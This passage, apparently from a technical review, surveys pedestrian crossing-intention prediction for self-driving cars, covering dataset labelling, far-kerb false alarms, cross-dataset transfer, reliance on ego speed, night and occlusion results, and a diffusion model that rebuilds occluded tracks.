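Zebra crossings and traffic lights helped, while the other types of object lowered the score when added alone. This suggests a weakness in the 2021 mask, which represented vehicles and people but could not show the colour of a light. The evidence is indirect, however, because Yao and colleagues predicted intention instead of action in this test and described each object by a few numbers.

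Two of their examples show how context can help or mislead. For a person waiting at a bus stop, the scene information raised the score for "not crossing" from 0.35 to 0.89. For a person waiting to cross a road with no zebra crossing, light or sign, it lowered the score for "crossing" from 0.80 to 0.31. The model had apparently learned that people cross at marked places, which made it worse at recognising someone about to cross elsewhere.

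### The example images

Yang, Zhang and colleagues supported their explanation with example images from JAAD in which Global PCPA was right and PCPA was wrong. The images show pedestrians whose direction was unclear, who were partly hidden, or who were in poor visibility. The mask could plausibly have helped when direction was unclear by showing whether the person stood on the pavement or in the road. When the person was partly hidden, the visible road and the other people might have made up for the missing legs or shoulders. Poor visibility is harder to explain this way, because it also degrades the image the mask is made from.

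Both models were wrong in two further images. One showed a pedestrian near the far edge of the road who had already crossed, but half a second of video may be too short to show that. The other showed a pedestrian in poor light, so both the successes and the failures include examples with poor visibility. Since the test set has no night clips, the dark image provides little evidence about driving at night.

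A single image of a confident error on the far kerb proves that the error can happen and suggests what to test next. But such images do not show how often each model fails in a given situation, or whether the mask caused the difference.

Images in which one model is right and another wrong are also easy to find, so someone could collect convincing pictures in favour of almost any model. Kotseruba and colleagues compared three models of different types and found that they disagreed on about 25% of the windows in the full JAAD set, 30% in the subset and 42% in PIE. The PCPA paper shows PCPA predicting correctly for pedestrians who face away from the car or are heavily occluded, two of the difficulties that the later paper illustrates with PCPA's failures.

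Kotseruba and colleagues also found that crossers whom all three models missed typically appeared in images with low contrast or occlusion, and some of the scenes were crowded. But when the team compared easy, medium and difficult windows, occlusion, box size and facing direction were distributed in much the same way in each group. This does not prove that these conditions are harmless, because badly occluded windows were rare and the labels did not record which part of the body was hidden. Still, the pictures alone are weak evidence for the cause of the errors.

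A better method is to measure performance separately for each condition, as researchers later did, including with this model on Indian roads. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) describes a related technique, which measures an input's importance by shuffling its values among examples from one context and recording how far the score drops. If shuffling the masks of partly hidden pedestrians hardly changed the score, the mask could not be what helps the model with occlusion.

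### Smaller maps, graphs and depth

Later researchers kept scene context but looked for more compact ways to represent it. *CrossFeat Semantic Cross modal Attention for Pedestrian Behavior Forecasting* uses a segmentation map of only the current frame, instead of the full sequence of images. This saves computation, and a road's layout changes little in half a second.

TrajFusionNet+ (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) reduces the map much further. It builds a small graph from four of the observed frames, with the pedestrian in the centre. The graph connects the pedestrian to seven points: the two largest other pedestrians, the two largest vehicles, the middle of the road area, and the nearest points of the road and the pavement. Each connection records a distance and an angle in the image. A second branch receives the camera image with the pedestrian's past and predicted boxes drawn onto it. The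 graph has no point for a zebra crossing or a traffic light, the two objects that helped most in Yao and colleagues' test, so the model has to detect these from the image.

ADAPT, also from 2026, keeps the full segmentation map and adds estimated depth for the scene and for the pedestrian. A learned gate sets how much weight the close view and the wide view get in each example. Rahman and colleagues tested four changes to the model, but none removed the map, so the map's contribution is unknown.

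Models since Global PCPA have improved more clearly on the behaviour subset than on the full set. *ACIT* (2025) reached an AUC of 0.62 on the subset, up from 0.54, but was only one point better on the full set. Rahman and colleagues report different scores for ADAPT in different parts of their paper, from 0.70 to 0.73 on the subset and from 0.82 to 0.85 on the full set. Even a model with the best of these subset scores makes many errors on people close to the road.

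## Pedestrians who have just crossed and stand at the far kerb

A man crosses a two-lane road, steps onto the opposite pavement and stops to look at his phone. Two seconds later he looks much like someone waiting to cross, standing just as still, at the same distance from the road and with the same drivable surface beside him. Only his earlier movement distinguishes him from someone waiting, and the predictor no longer receives it. A 16-frame window covers about half a second, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about 80 centimetres. Once the man has been off the road for longer than that half-second, no frame in the window shows him on it.

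Right after a pedestrian steps onto the far kerb, he is still moving away from the road, which may be enough for a model to predict correctly. The model is more likely to predict wrongly that he will cross once he stops or turns to walk along the kerb. A segmentation mask then helps little, because it shows road next to him whether he has just crossed or is about to. Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed an example image of this error in 2021 and thought that the pedestrian's closeness to the road edge may have misled their model. But PCPA made the same mistake on that image without a mask, so the mask cannot be the whole explanation.

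### What the datasets record after a crossing

PIE tracks people from when they appear until they leave the camera's view, 13 seconds on average, so a track can continue after a crossing. Each bounding box is labelled "crossing", "not crossing", or "crossing-irrelevant" for someone who crosses a road outside the ego vehicle's path. No label means "has already crossed", so a person on the far kerb gets the same label as one waiting to cross.

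JAAD's tracks are less likely to include pedestrians standing at the far kerb because they last 4.7 seconds on average, about as long as it takes to walk across a 7-metre road. Many tracks must therefore lack the approach, part of the crossing or the time afterwards.

The standard benchmark then removes most of the far-kerb examples that the datasets do contain, because every window it takes from a pedestrian who crosses ends before the crossing starts. Of the 14 earlier models that Kotseruba and colleagues reviewed, six had sampled whole tracks, which could include the far kerb. The benchmark dropped this practice because models easily recognise people who are already in the road, which had inflated the scores.

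A pedestrian at the far kerb can still be labelled a non-crosser in the benchmark, for example if they finished crossing before the track began. The person labelled "not crossing" in the 2021 image was presumably such a case. People near the road who did not intend to cross accounted for 40% of the windows that all the compared models got wrong on both versions of JAAD. Some of them may have just crossed, but the labels do not show how many.

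A newer dataset, TRANS, gives an upper limit on how many pedestrians cross on camera and then stand at the far kerb. Guo, Mordan and Alahi (2022), in *Pedestrian Stop and Go Forecasting with Hybrid Feature Fusion*, built it from JAAD, PIE and TITAN, a collection of driving videos from Tokyo. TRANS marks each change between walking and standing if both states last longer than half a second, so these pedestrians should appear as "stops". It includes 73 people who stop in JAAD and 528 in PIE, but these totals also cover everyone who stopped before crossing or for an unrelated reason. Nobody appears to have published a count of the far-kerb cases alone.

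### How much a remembered crossing would help

An invented example gives a rough idea of what a predictor loses by keeping no record of who has already crossed. Suppose a car's camera sees 1,000 people, one at a time, at the edge of an undivided road, and 300 of them will step into the road within two seconds. That is 30%, close to the 28% of pedestrians in PIE who cross. Suppose also that 1% of those 300 finished crossing the same road two seconds ago, compared with 20% of the other 700.

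| | Just crossed | Did not just cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will enter the road | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Will not enter | 140 | 560 | 700 |

Without any history, the probability that a person will enter is 30%. For someone who has just crossed, it is 3 / 143, or about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(just crossed | will enter) / P(just crossed | will not enter)

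= (300 / 700) × (0.01 / 0.20) = 0.021

This estimate depends heavily on the ratio 0.01 / 0.20, which nobody has measured. If 5% of pedestrians about to enter the road had just crossed, instead of 1%, the probability would be about 10%.

Tracking errors weaken the evidence too. Suppose the car correctly records 90% of the people who just crossed, but also wrongly records 5% of everyone else as having crossed, perhaps because the tracker swapped two people as they passed each other. About 18 of the 300 who will enter are then recorded as having crossed, along with 154 of the other 700, so the probability that a person with this record will enter is again about 10%. But 15 of those 18 never crossed, and the car would underestimate the risk from them as they are about to cross for the first time.

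### People who enter the road again

Some people go back, for instance to pick up something they dropped or to fetch a child. PedAnalyze's *Pedestrian Behavior Tags*, a list of labels for pedestrian behaviour, includes "retreat" for walking backwards, "pause-start" for stopping briefly and then going on, and "re-group" for a group that moves back together. The list does not include how often these behaviours occur.

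On a road with a median, a recent crossing can make another one more likely, because the median is the far kerb of the first half of the road and the near kerb of the second. Suppose 60% of the people about to leave a median for the second half reached it two seconds ago, compared with 40% of those who will stay longer. If the starting probability is again 30%, learning that someone arrived two seconds ago raises it to 39%.

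Junctions cause a similar problem. Someone who has crossed the ego vehicle's road may go on to cross the side street, which matters if the vehicle is about to turn into that street but hardly matters if it is driving straight on. "Has crossed" must therefore refer to a particular stretch of road.

### Longer observation

One remedy is a longer window. Two seconds after the man left the road, the window would have to cover about two and a half seconds to include his last steps on it. Longer windows have had mixed results in experiments. Rasouli and colleagues tested windows of up to 1.5 seconds with their five-input network on PIE. For crossings one to two seconds ahead, lengthening the window from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds helped slightly, but performance dropped quickly as the window grew longer. They suspected that longer windows add noise, since the car's speed can change a lot in 1.5 seconds.

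TAMformer, a 2023 model, can use every frame of a pedestrian seen so far, from 16 to 106 frames. Its reported F1 scores on PIE were 0.76 for crossings two seconds ahead and 0.65 for four seconds. Vinkestijn and You retrained it with only the last 16 frames, and the better of their two versions scored 0.64 and 0.60. The training and scoring also differed, so the shorter window may not explain the whole drop. Their own best model scored 0.74 and 0.66 with 16 frames.

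These tests provide little evidence about pedestrians at the far kerb, though, because each crosser's windows came from before the crossing. The extra frames therefore showed more of the approach but never a completed crossing.

### Predicting stops and starts

A person standing on the far kerb has to start walking before entering the road again. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict such changes up to two seconds ahead. For a standing person, the model predicts whether they will "go", and for a walking person, whether they will "stop". It receives images, the motion of the box, labels for behaviour such as looking and nodding, and a few facts about the scene. The test sets were balanced, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 50%. These are the scores of the full model, in per cent, for different lengths of observation:

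| Observation | Go, JAAD | Go, PIE | Stop, JAAD | Stop, PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 73.6 | 62.6 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| 1 second | 85.9 | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| 2 seconds | 86.7 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 67.9 |
| 3 seconds | 85.1 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 67.2 |

Most of the gain came within the first second, and the third second added almost nothing or lowered the score. Since TRANS covers whole tracks, its windows may well include people on the far kerb, but Guo and colleagues did not score them separately.

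The high "go" score on JAAD may not carry over to pedestrians who have just crossed. Six fixed facts alone, including the number of lanes, the presence of a marked crossing and whether the person moves across or along the road, gave 74% on JAAD but only 55% on PIE. These facts are nearly all the same for somebody who has just used a zebra crossing and somebody about to use it. A "go" also doesn't indicate where the person will walk, and many people on the far kerb will continue along the pavement.

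### Storing the crossing as a state

Instead of keeping several seconds of video, a car could store a "has crossed" state for each tracked pedestrian and set it when the person's feet leave the road on the opposite side. Kooij and colleagues' 2014 model already had a similar state for whether the pedestrian had seen the car.

Yao and colleagues came closest to testing a crossing state. They used the existing labels in JAAD and PIE to divide standing and walking into seven actions, including "crossed and standing" and "crossed and walking". Training the model to recognise the current action raised its AUC for crossing intention on PIE from 0.72 to 0.76, and training it to predict future actions as well raised the AUC to 0.78. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74 in the first case and to 0.79 in the second, because the model now missed some people who wanted to cross.

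The model was poor at recognising the actions themselves. Its mean average precision across the action classes was 0.24 at best, while a random ranking would score about 0.14 if all seven classes occurred in the test data. Yao and colleagues gave no separate result for the two "crossed" classes. They trained the network on segments of only 30 frames, or one second, so it had little opportunity to learn to retain information about a crossing for longer.

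An explicit "has crossed" state set by the tracker avoids that difficulty, but it has to expire when the pedestrian turns back or reaches the edge of another road. It also fails if the camera never saw the crossing, for example because the car came round a corner when the pedestrian was already on the pavement.

Even a perfect memory of crossings would hardly change the score on the present benchmark, so the idea needs a separate test. The test would need little new annotation, because PIE labels crossing frame by frame. Researchers could take windows from one, two and three seconds after each crossing ends, check whether the person enters the road again, and count the false alarms with and without the stored state.

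### Lane position and body heading

When the car has no record of the crossing, the pedestrian's position relative to the car's lane can still show how urgent the situation is. On a two-lane road with right-hand traffic, someone who crosses from the car's right ends up on the left, beyond the oncoming lane. To return to the car's lane, they must first cross about 3.5 metres of road, which takes 2.3 seconds at walking pace. Someone who crosses from the left ends up beside the car's lane and could re-enter it in one step. A mask that labels both lanes as "road" does not capture this difference.

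Heading is also useful, since a person who has just crossed often still faces away from the road. Vinkestijn and You found that four seconds before the event, 73% of the crossers in PIE had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of non-crossers. If the same shares applied to the 1,000 people in the example, a head turned away would lower the probability of entering the road from 30% to 16%. A reliable memory of the crossing would lower it much further, to 2%. A head turned back towards the road would then raise that 2% to about 4%, assuming the two clues are independent.

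### Needless braking or a missed return

A false alarm on the far kerb often comes after the car has yielded. The pedestrian has crossed and the road is clear, but the predictor still outputs "crossing", so the car stays where it is. A moving car may brake for no visible reason and surprise the driver behind. In the example, braking for everyone who has just crossed would mean 140 needless stops for every three useful ones.

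The opposite error is rarer and much worse. If p is the probability that the person enters the road, braking has the lower expected cost when

cost of ignoring an entry / cost of needless braking > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is 2.3 at 30% and about 47 at 2%. Hitting a pedestrian is surely more than 47 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, so if every ignored entry led to a collision, the car should brake even for people who have just crossed.

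The car can often wait and react if the pedestrian turns round. At 10 metres per second, with half a second to respond and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 13 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car can keep its speed and continue to watch him. If he is only 10 metres ahead, it can no longer stop in time, so it should already have slowed down if he is next to its lane and has begun to turn. The car should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that he will cross again, but keep tracking him until it has passed.

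## 2022 to 2025: tests that broke scores down by condition

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers looked for the situations in which crossing predictors fail. Some tested trained models on footage from other roads. Others kept the same footage and scored groups of pedestrians separately, such as people who were standing, partly hidden or out at night.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

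The main early study, *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022), trained eleven models separately on PIE, JAAD-beh and JAAD-all, then tested each trained model on all three datasets. The models ranged from single-frame classifiers to PCPA, and none received ego speed as an input.

Every model did worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round. Some scored below random guessing weighted by the share of pedestrians who cross. Models trained on JAAD-all did well on JAAD-beh, but JAAD-all contains JAAD-beh, so this is weak evidence of how they would do on new roads. The usual ranking of models also changed, with C3D and I3D, two general networks for recognising actions in video, doing about as well as models designed for pedestrians.

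The paper shows these results only in a chart, but it gives numbers for a related test. The team averaged the predictions of three copies of a model, one trained on each dataset. These are the AUCs for I3D:

| Test set | Copy trained on the same dataset | Average of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| JAAD-beh | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| JAAD-all | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The two copies trained on JAAD lowered the score on PIE, but the extra copies helped on JAAD-beh, probably because that subset is too small to learn much from. One of the three copies was always trained on the same dataset it was tested on, so a model could do worse on entirely unfamiliar roads than the scores in the last column.

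The team also checked calibration, which is whether a model's probabilities can be taken at face value. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions n_m in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

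Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out data. On familiar data, it had the lowest average error of the six methods, 0.042. With the three averaged copies, its error was 0.085, slightly worse than with no correction (0.077). A planner that brakes above a fixed probability could therefore brake too often or too rarely in a new city, even if the model still ranks pedestrians well by how likely they are to cross.

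Landry and Akhloufi's experiment with joint training on PIE and JAAD shows a similar shift. On JAAD, PCPA's recall rose from 0.66 to 0.85 and its precision fell from 0.50 to 0.35, while its AUC hardly changed (0.77 and 0.76). The model was about as good as before at distinguishing pedestrians who would cross from those who wouldn't, but it predicted "crossing" much more often.

### How much of the drop comes from the move?

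Vinkestijn and You published numbers for direct transfer in 2026. They trained models only on PIE and tested them on both PIE and JAAD-beh. TrEP and PVIM rely mostly on positions and motion, and the third model is their own vision-language model. These are the AUCs:

| Model | PIE, 2 s ahead | JAAD, 2 s ahead | PIE, 4 s ahead | JAAD, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
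| PVIM | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Vision-language model | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The speeds for JAAD had to be estimated from the video, but that probably did not cause the drop, since TrEP scored the same on PIE with estimated speeds as with measured ones. The last column is weak evidence because it rests on only 59 windows, about 20 of them with crossers. Random guessing on a test that small could give an AUC anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.66.

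Much of TrEP's drop in AUC, from 0.88 on PIE to 0.58 on JAAD-beh, probably comes from a harder test set. Models trained on JAAD-beh also score low on it, including Global PCPA from 2021 (0.54) and ACIT from 2025 (0.62). TrEP was not trained on JAAD, and its score falls between theirs. The comparison is rough, because those two models predicted one to two seconds ahead and their AUC may have been computed differently. Measuring the loss from the change of dataset alone would require training one copy of a model on JAAD and another on PIE, then testing both on the same JAAD windows.

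### Mistakes about the same people

Rasouli and Kotseruba's 2024 benchmark stayed within each dataset. They took overlapping half-second windows from one to three seconds before each event.

On PIE, PedFormer was right in 89% of single windows. When a pedestrian counted as correct only if the model was right in every window, PedFormer's accuracy per pedestrian fell from 91% to 80% and its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The other three models dropped to accuracies between 72% and 74% under this rule.

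PedFormer's mistakes were concentrated in a minority of pedestrians. The dataset provided about 6.5 windows per pedestrian. If the prediction for each window had an independent 11% chance of being wrong, only 47% of pedestrians (0.89^6.5) would have had no mistakes, but 80% had none. Averaging successive predictions would make the output steadier but would not help much with the minority, because PedFormer was repeatedly wrong about them.

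### Walking, standing and vehicle speed

Rasouli and Kotseruba split the PIE results by situation to find out what makes some pedestrians harder to predict. PedFormer's average precision was 0.929 for people who were walking and 0.820 for people who were standing. It fell from 0.950 when the ego vehicle was stationary to 0.163 when the vehicle was moving faster than 30 km/h.

They gave two reasons for the fall with speed. The car's own motion distorts how pedestrians appear to move in the image, and people are less predictable when they have to negotiate with a moving car. Both are plausible, but the share of crossers also differs greatly between the groups, and average precision depends on that share.

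| Group | Windows | Crossers (score of a random ranking) | PedFormer's average precision | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1,361 | 51% | 0.929 | 0.93 |
| Standing | 3,097 | 18% | 0.820 | 0.94 |
| Vehicle stationary | 1,002 | 79% | 0.950 | 0.85 |
| Up to 5 km/h | 359 | 47% | 0.876 | 0.89 |
| 5–10 km/h | 364 | 28% | 0.854 | 0.93 |
| 10–20 km/h | 835 | 10% | 0.725 | 0.94 |
| 20–30 km/h | 1,206 | 7% | 0.407 | 0.86 |
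| Over 30 km/h | 692 | 4% | 0.163 | 0.79 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures to roughly remove the effect of the share of crossers. The calculation assumes that PedFormer's scores for crossers and non-crossers form two bell curves of equal width, and finds how far apart the curves must be to produce the published average precision. As a check, the same method converts PedFormer's overall AUC of 0.94 into an average precision of 0.88, which matches the published value.

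Average precision is more than 20 points lower when the vehicle is travelling at 10–20 km/h than when it is stationary, but the estimated AUC is higher. This part of the decline comes from crossings becoming rarer. Above 20 km/h the estimated AUC falls too, so Rasouli and Kotseruba's explanation may well hold at those speeds. The fastest group contains only 25 windows with crossers, so its estimate is very uncertain.

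The low average precision at high speed still matters, because a car that braked for the highest-ranked people would mostly brake needlessly. Crossings are so rare in that group that even a fairly good ranking puts many non-crossers above the crossers.

The difference between walking and standing people disappears after the correction. But the results for the standing group may hide poor predictions for people about to step off the kerb, because the group also includes people at bus stops or in conversation, who are often easy to classify as not crossing.

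Surprisingly, PedFormer did worst on the tallest bounding boxes, which mostly belong to people close to the car, to whom a moving car has the least time to react. Its average precision was 0.736 for boxes taller than 300 pixels, compared with 0.896 for those under 80 pixels. The shares of crossers were similar, 32% and 28%, so they cannot explain the gap. Rasouli and Kotseruba suspected that other factors vary along with box size.

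### Ego speed as a shortcut

The counts in the table also show how well the vehicle's speed predicts crossing without any information about the pedestrian. The ego vehicle was stationary in 63% of the windows with crossers. A rule that outputs "crossing" whenever the vehicle is stationary and "not crossing" otherwise would be right in 85% of all windows, compared with 83% to 89% for the four trained models. Ranking pedestrians only by the vehicle's speed group gives an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the trained models.

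*Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) directly tested this reliance using the PIE dataset. A model trained on speed alone reached an AUC of 0.83. The team then shuffled one input at a time in five existing models. On average, shuffling the bounding boxes lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, speed by 5.1, the image around the pedestrian by 4.7 and body pose by only 1.3.

In a more targeted test, the team took cases in which a pedestrian crossed and the car slowed down, and replaced the car's speeds with those of cars that kept a constant speed. AUC fell by 12.8 points. The reverse swap, which paired pedestrians who didn't cross with the speeds of slowing cars, lowered AUC by 7.8 points. The models had apparently learned to use the driver's reaction as well as the pedestrian's behaviour.

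That is harmless while a car waits at a red light, but it becomes dangerous if the driver has not reacted. The team picked out several such situations, in which everyone crossed and accuracy is therefore the same as recall:

| Situation | Crossers | Found by the worst and best model |
|---|---|---|
| Car accelerates | 17 | 12% and 41% |
| Car turns on a green light | 28 | 21% and 46% |
| Car keeps its speed, no junction or zebra crossing | 8 | 25% and 38% |

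Even the best model missed more than half of the people in each group, although it had to predict only half a second ahead. But the groups are small, and finding seven of 17 people is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 64%.

The team tried replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian shrinks. PCPA's AUC was 0.81 with this input, compared with a published 0.86 with speed. Swapping the new input between slowing and constant-speed cases lowered the score by 6.9 points, compared with 12.8 for speed, so the models relied on it less. But if a pedestrian is standing ahead of the car, the distance shrinks at almost exactly the car's speed, so the new input still contains much of the driver's reaction.

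Newer models also have this problem. When Vinkestijn and You removed ego speed from their vision-language model's prompt, F1 for crossings two seconds ahead fell from 0.63 to 0.47. Removing any one of the other six cues changed F1 by at most 0.04.

### Indian roads by day and night

PIE was poorly suited to testing two of the four failures because it has no night footage and most of its traffic is orderly. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of more than 5,000 pedestrians, filmed by day and night on crowded Indian roads, many without pavements, signals or marked crossings. Annotators labelled occlusion in every bounding box and recorded whether each pedestrian and the car influenced each other's movements.

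Drivers there seldom yield, even at crossings. Pedestrians often hesitate, stop or change direction after starting to cross, which the paper calls "rolling behavior". The ego vehicle's median speed is 30 km/h, whereas in PIE the ego vehicle is often stationary.

Bokkasam and colleagues compared eight models on three datasets. They divided IDD-PeD into training and test data, so they presumably retrained the models on it. These are the AUCs:

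| Model | Main input | JAAD | PIE | IDD-PeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | one image | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| ConvLSTM | image sequence | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| C3D | image sequence | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| I3D | image sequence | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| SF-GRU | images, pose, motion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| SingleRNN | images, pose, motion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| PCPA | images, pose, motion | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
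| MaskPCPA | the same plus a scene mask | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

MaskPCPA is Global PCPA under another name, since the paper's reference list gives Yang, Zhang and colleagues' work as its source. The abstract reports a performance drop of "up to 15%", but this is PCPA's fall from 0.86 to 0.71. MaskPCPA, which was supposed to benefit from seeing the whole road, lost the most, falling from 0.86 to 0.61, which is 25 points, or 29% of its score on PIE.

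Bokkasam and colleagues suggest that MaskPCPA was too small for such complicated scenes, with 3 million parameters against PCPA's 31 million. Landry and Akhloufi list similar sizes, but Rahman and colleagues give 61 million for the 2021 model, perhaps because they also count the networks that process the images. Size alone is therefore an uncertain explanation. The mask may also have been less useful, because a segmentation network can have difficulty finding the edge of a road that has no pavement, and the layout of a street is less helpful for predicting where people will cross if they cross everywhere.

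All the models that use the car's speed may have done worse because they could no longer rely on it as a shortcut. If drivers rarely slow down for pedestrians, speed is a poor predictor of who will cross. Training the models without speed on both PIE and IDD-PeD would show how much of the drop this explains.

### Occlusion and darkness within IDD-PeD

Bokkasam and colleagues also divided the IDD-PeD results by condition. These are the AUCs for three of the models:

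| Condition | I3D | SF-GRU | PCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No occlusion | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Occlusion | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Day | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| No interaction with the car | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Interaction with the car | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Signal or marked crossing | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Night lowered the scores by 9 to 14 points and left I3D and SF-GRU close to chance. Occlusion lowered them by only 1 to 3 points, which could easily be random variation. Bokkasam and colleagues think occlusion does little harm as long as enough frames in the window show the person clearly.

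I3D and PCPA did worse at places with signals or marked crossings, even though pedestrians should be more predictable there, according to the paper. Most encounters in the dataset took place elsewhere, so the models may have had too few examples of such places to learn from.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues had recommended a view of the whole scene for occlusion and darkness. MaskPCPA has no separate results for these conditions, so its 25-point drop does not show whether such a view helps in either.

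The same paper includes four models that forecast a pedestrian's path rather than whether they will cross. For these models, the pattern is reversed. Occlusion increased the squared position error 1.5 seconds ahead by 22% to 44%. Night increased it by 4% to 5% for two models that rely heavily on images and reduced it by about 9% for two that use bounding boxes.

The hand-drawn boxes probably explain why the box-based models performed so well at night. An annotator can find a barely visible person by going back and forth through the video, so the box can be nearly as accurate at night as by day. A car has to detect the person on its own from the same dark image. The tests may also understate the effect of occlusion on crossing prediction, because annotators draw boxes around occluded people whom a detector would miss.

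### Separating a hard condition from a new dataset

PCPA's AUC was 0.86 on PIE's daytime footage, 0.74 on IDD-PeD by day and 0.65 on IDD-PeD at night. The 12-point drop between the two daytime results reflects a change of country, streets, cameras, drivers and annotators. Only the nine-point drop from day to night within IDD-PeD can be attributed to darkness. Comparing PIE directly with IDD-PeD at night would wrongly attribute all 21 points to darkness.

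| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| One trained model, tested on PIE and on JAAD | poor transfer and a harder test set together |
| Training on JAAD or on PIE, testing both on JAAD | poor transfer |
| Training and testing within PIE, then within IDD-PeD | how hard each dataset is for that model |
| Day and night within IDD-PeD | night and everything that changes with it |
| The same video, original and artificially darkened or covered | darkness or occlusion alone |

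Pedestrians can also behave differently from one country to another. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Machine Learning Methods* (Zhang, 2024) compared crossing behaviour in Japan and Germany and found both similarities and differences. A model trained in one country could therefore fail in another even if every pedestrian were clearly visible.

Even within one dataset, comparing day and night scores leaves some doubt about the effect of light, because the night footage may show different streets and people. The models may also have had fewer night examples to learn from. In that case, more night footage would help, but not where the camera failed to record the pedestrian's body.

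## Occlusion: hidden bodies, interrupted tracks and people not yet seen

Occlusion hardly lowered crossing-prediction scores on Indian roads, but those tests used hand-drawn bounding boxes. When a predictor runs in a moving car, an obstacle can cause three problems. A parked car may hide a woman's legs, so a pose estimator cannot tell whether she is walking. She may then disappear behind a van, which interrupts her track. Or she may have been standing behind the van since before the camera car turned into the street, so she has no track and the predictor has nothing to classify.

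*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022), a paper on robots that move through crowds, distinguishes interrupted tracks from unseen people by whether the robot saw the person during its observation window. The occlusion is short-term if it did and long-term if it did not. By this definition, when a pedestrian disappears for a full second, a crossing predictor with a half-second window faces a long-term occlusion, even if the car had tracked her for ten seconds before.

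The JAAD and PIE datasets label occlusion only by how much of a person is hidden. Partial occlusion means 25 to 75% is hidden and full occlusion means more than 75%, according to *Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (Melo, Martín and colleagues, 2024).

### Hidden legs and shrunken boxes

Fang and López's skeleton method used joints from the legs and shoulders, so a car that hides somebody from the waist down removes most of the evidence about walking. A pose estimator usually still outputs a position for each hidden joint, with a low confidence score. A predictor that receives only the coordinates can't distinguish these guesses from measurements. Passing on the confidence scores, or leaving out joints that score below a threshold, avoids this. FHPE-Net uses the head instead, which parked cars hide less often than the legs.

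Detectors for partly hidden people also rely on visible parts. Melo and colleagues describe HAPNet, a 2022 network that links heads to bodies, and other methods that recognise separate body parts. These methods help find the person but do not determine how the hidden legs are moving.

Partial occlusion can also distort the size of the detector's box. An adult 20 metres away is 85 pixels tall in the camera from the earlier examples. If only the upper half is visible and the detector draws its box around that half, the box is as tall as that of a fully visible adult 40 metres away. When the person steps clear of the parked car, the box doubles in height within a few frames, while a car approaching at 10 metres per second would enlarge it by only about 1.7% per frame. A model that uses box growth as a cue for distance would get a badly wrong input just as the person emerges.

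### When the track breaks

While a person is out of sight, a typical tracker predicts her position from her recent motion. It then links a new detection to the old track if the detected box overlaps the predicted one enough. This works less well if she changes speed or direction while hidden.

The pedestrian in the earlier example stands 3 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, so her box drifts outward at 75 pixels per second. If a van hides her for half a second, the tracker predicts that her box will reappear about 38 pixels further out. But if she started walking towards the car's path as she disappeared, her box will reappear in its old column. She is then 15 metres away and her box is about 33 pixels wide, so the predicted and actual boxes do not overlap, and the tracker may give her a new identity. If she had stood still, she would have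 kept her old identity. Tracks are therefore more likely to break for people who begin to cross behind an obstacle, and these are the people it is most important for the car to track.

A new identity also delays prediction, because a predictor that needs 16 frames from one track has to wait half a second before its first output. In that time the car travels another 5 metres. Any stored record that the person has already crossed is lost too. The standard benchmark doesn't measure these effects because its tracks are linked by hand.

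### Rebuilding the missing boxes

*Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, from November 2025, describes ODM, a predictor that fills gaps in a pedestrian's track before predicting whether the pedestrian will cross. A diffusion model, the kind often used to generate images, learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. ODM's data are 15 frames of bounding boxes and ego speed.

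1. **Mask frames.** The experimenters hide one to five of the 15 frames, either scattered or in a row.
2. **Add noise.** In training, the complete sequence X₀ gets more and more random noise ε over 100 steps: Xₖ = √aₖ · X₀ + √(1 − aₖ) · ε. The number aₖ falls from almost one to almost zero, so by the last step hardly anything of the boxes remains. A network receives the noisy sequence and the visible frames, and learns to estimate the noise.
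3. **Remove noise.** For a new pedestrian, the model starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards.
4. **Hold on to the visible frames.** At every step, the model recalculates the visible frames from the real measurements and uses the network's estimate only for the hidden ones.
5. **Classify.** A second network receives the rebuilt sequence and outputs "crossing" or "not crossing".

The fourth step contains the central equation:

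Xₖ₋₁ = M ⊙ Hₖ₋₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ Vₖ₋₁

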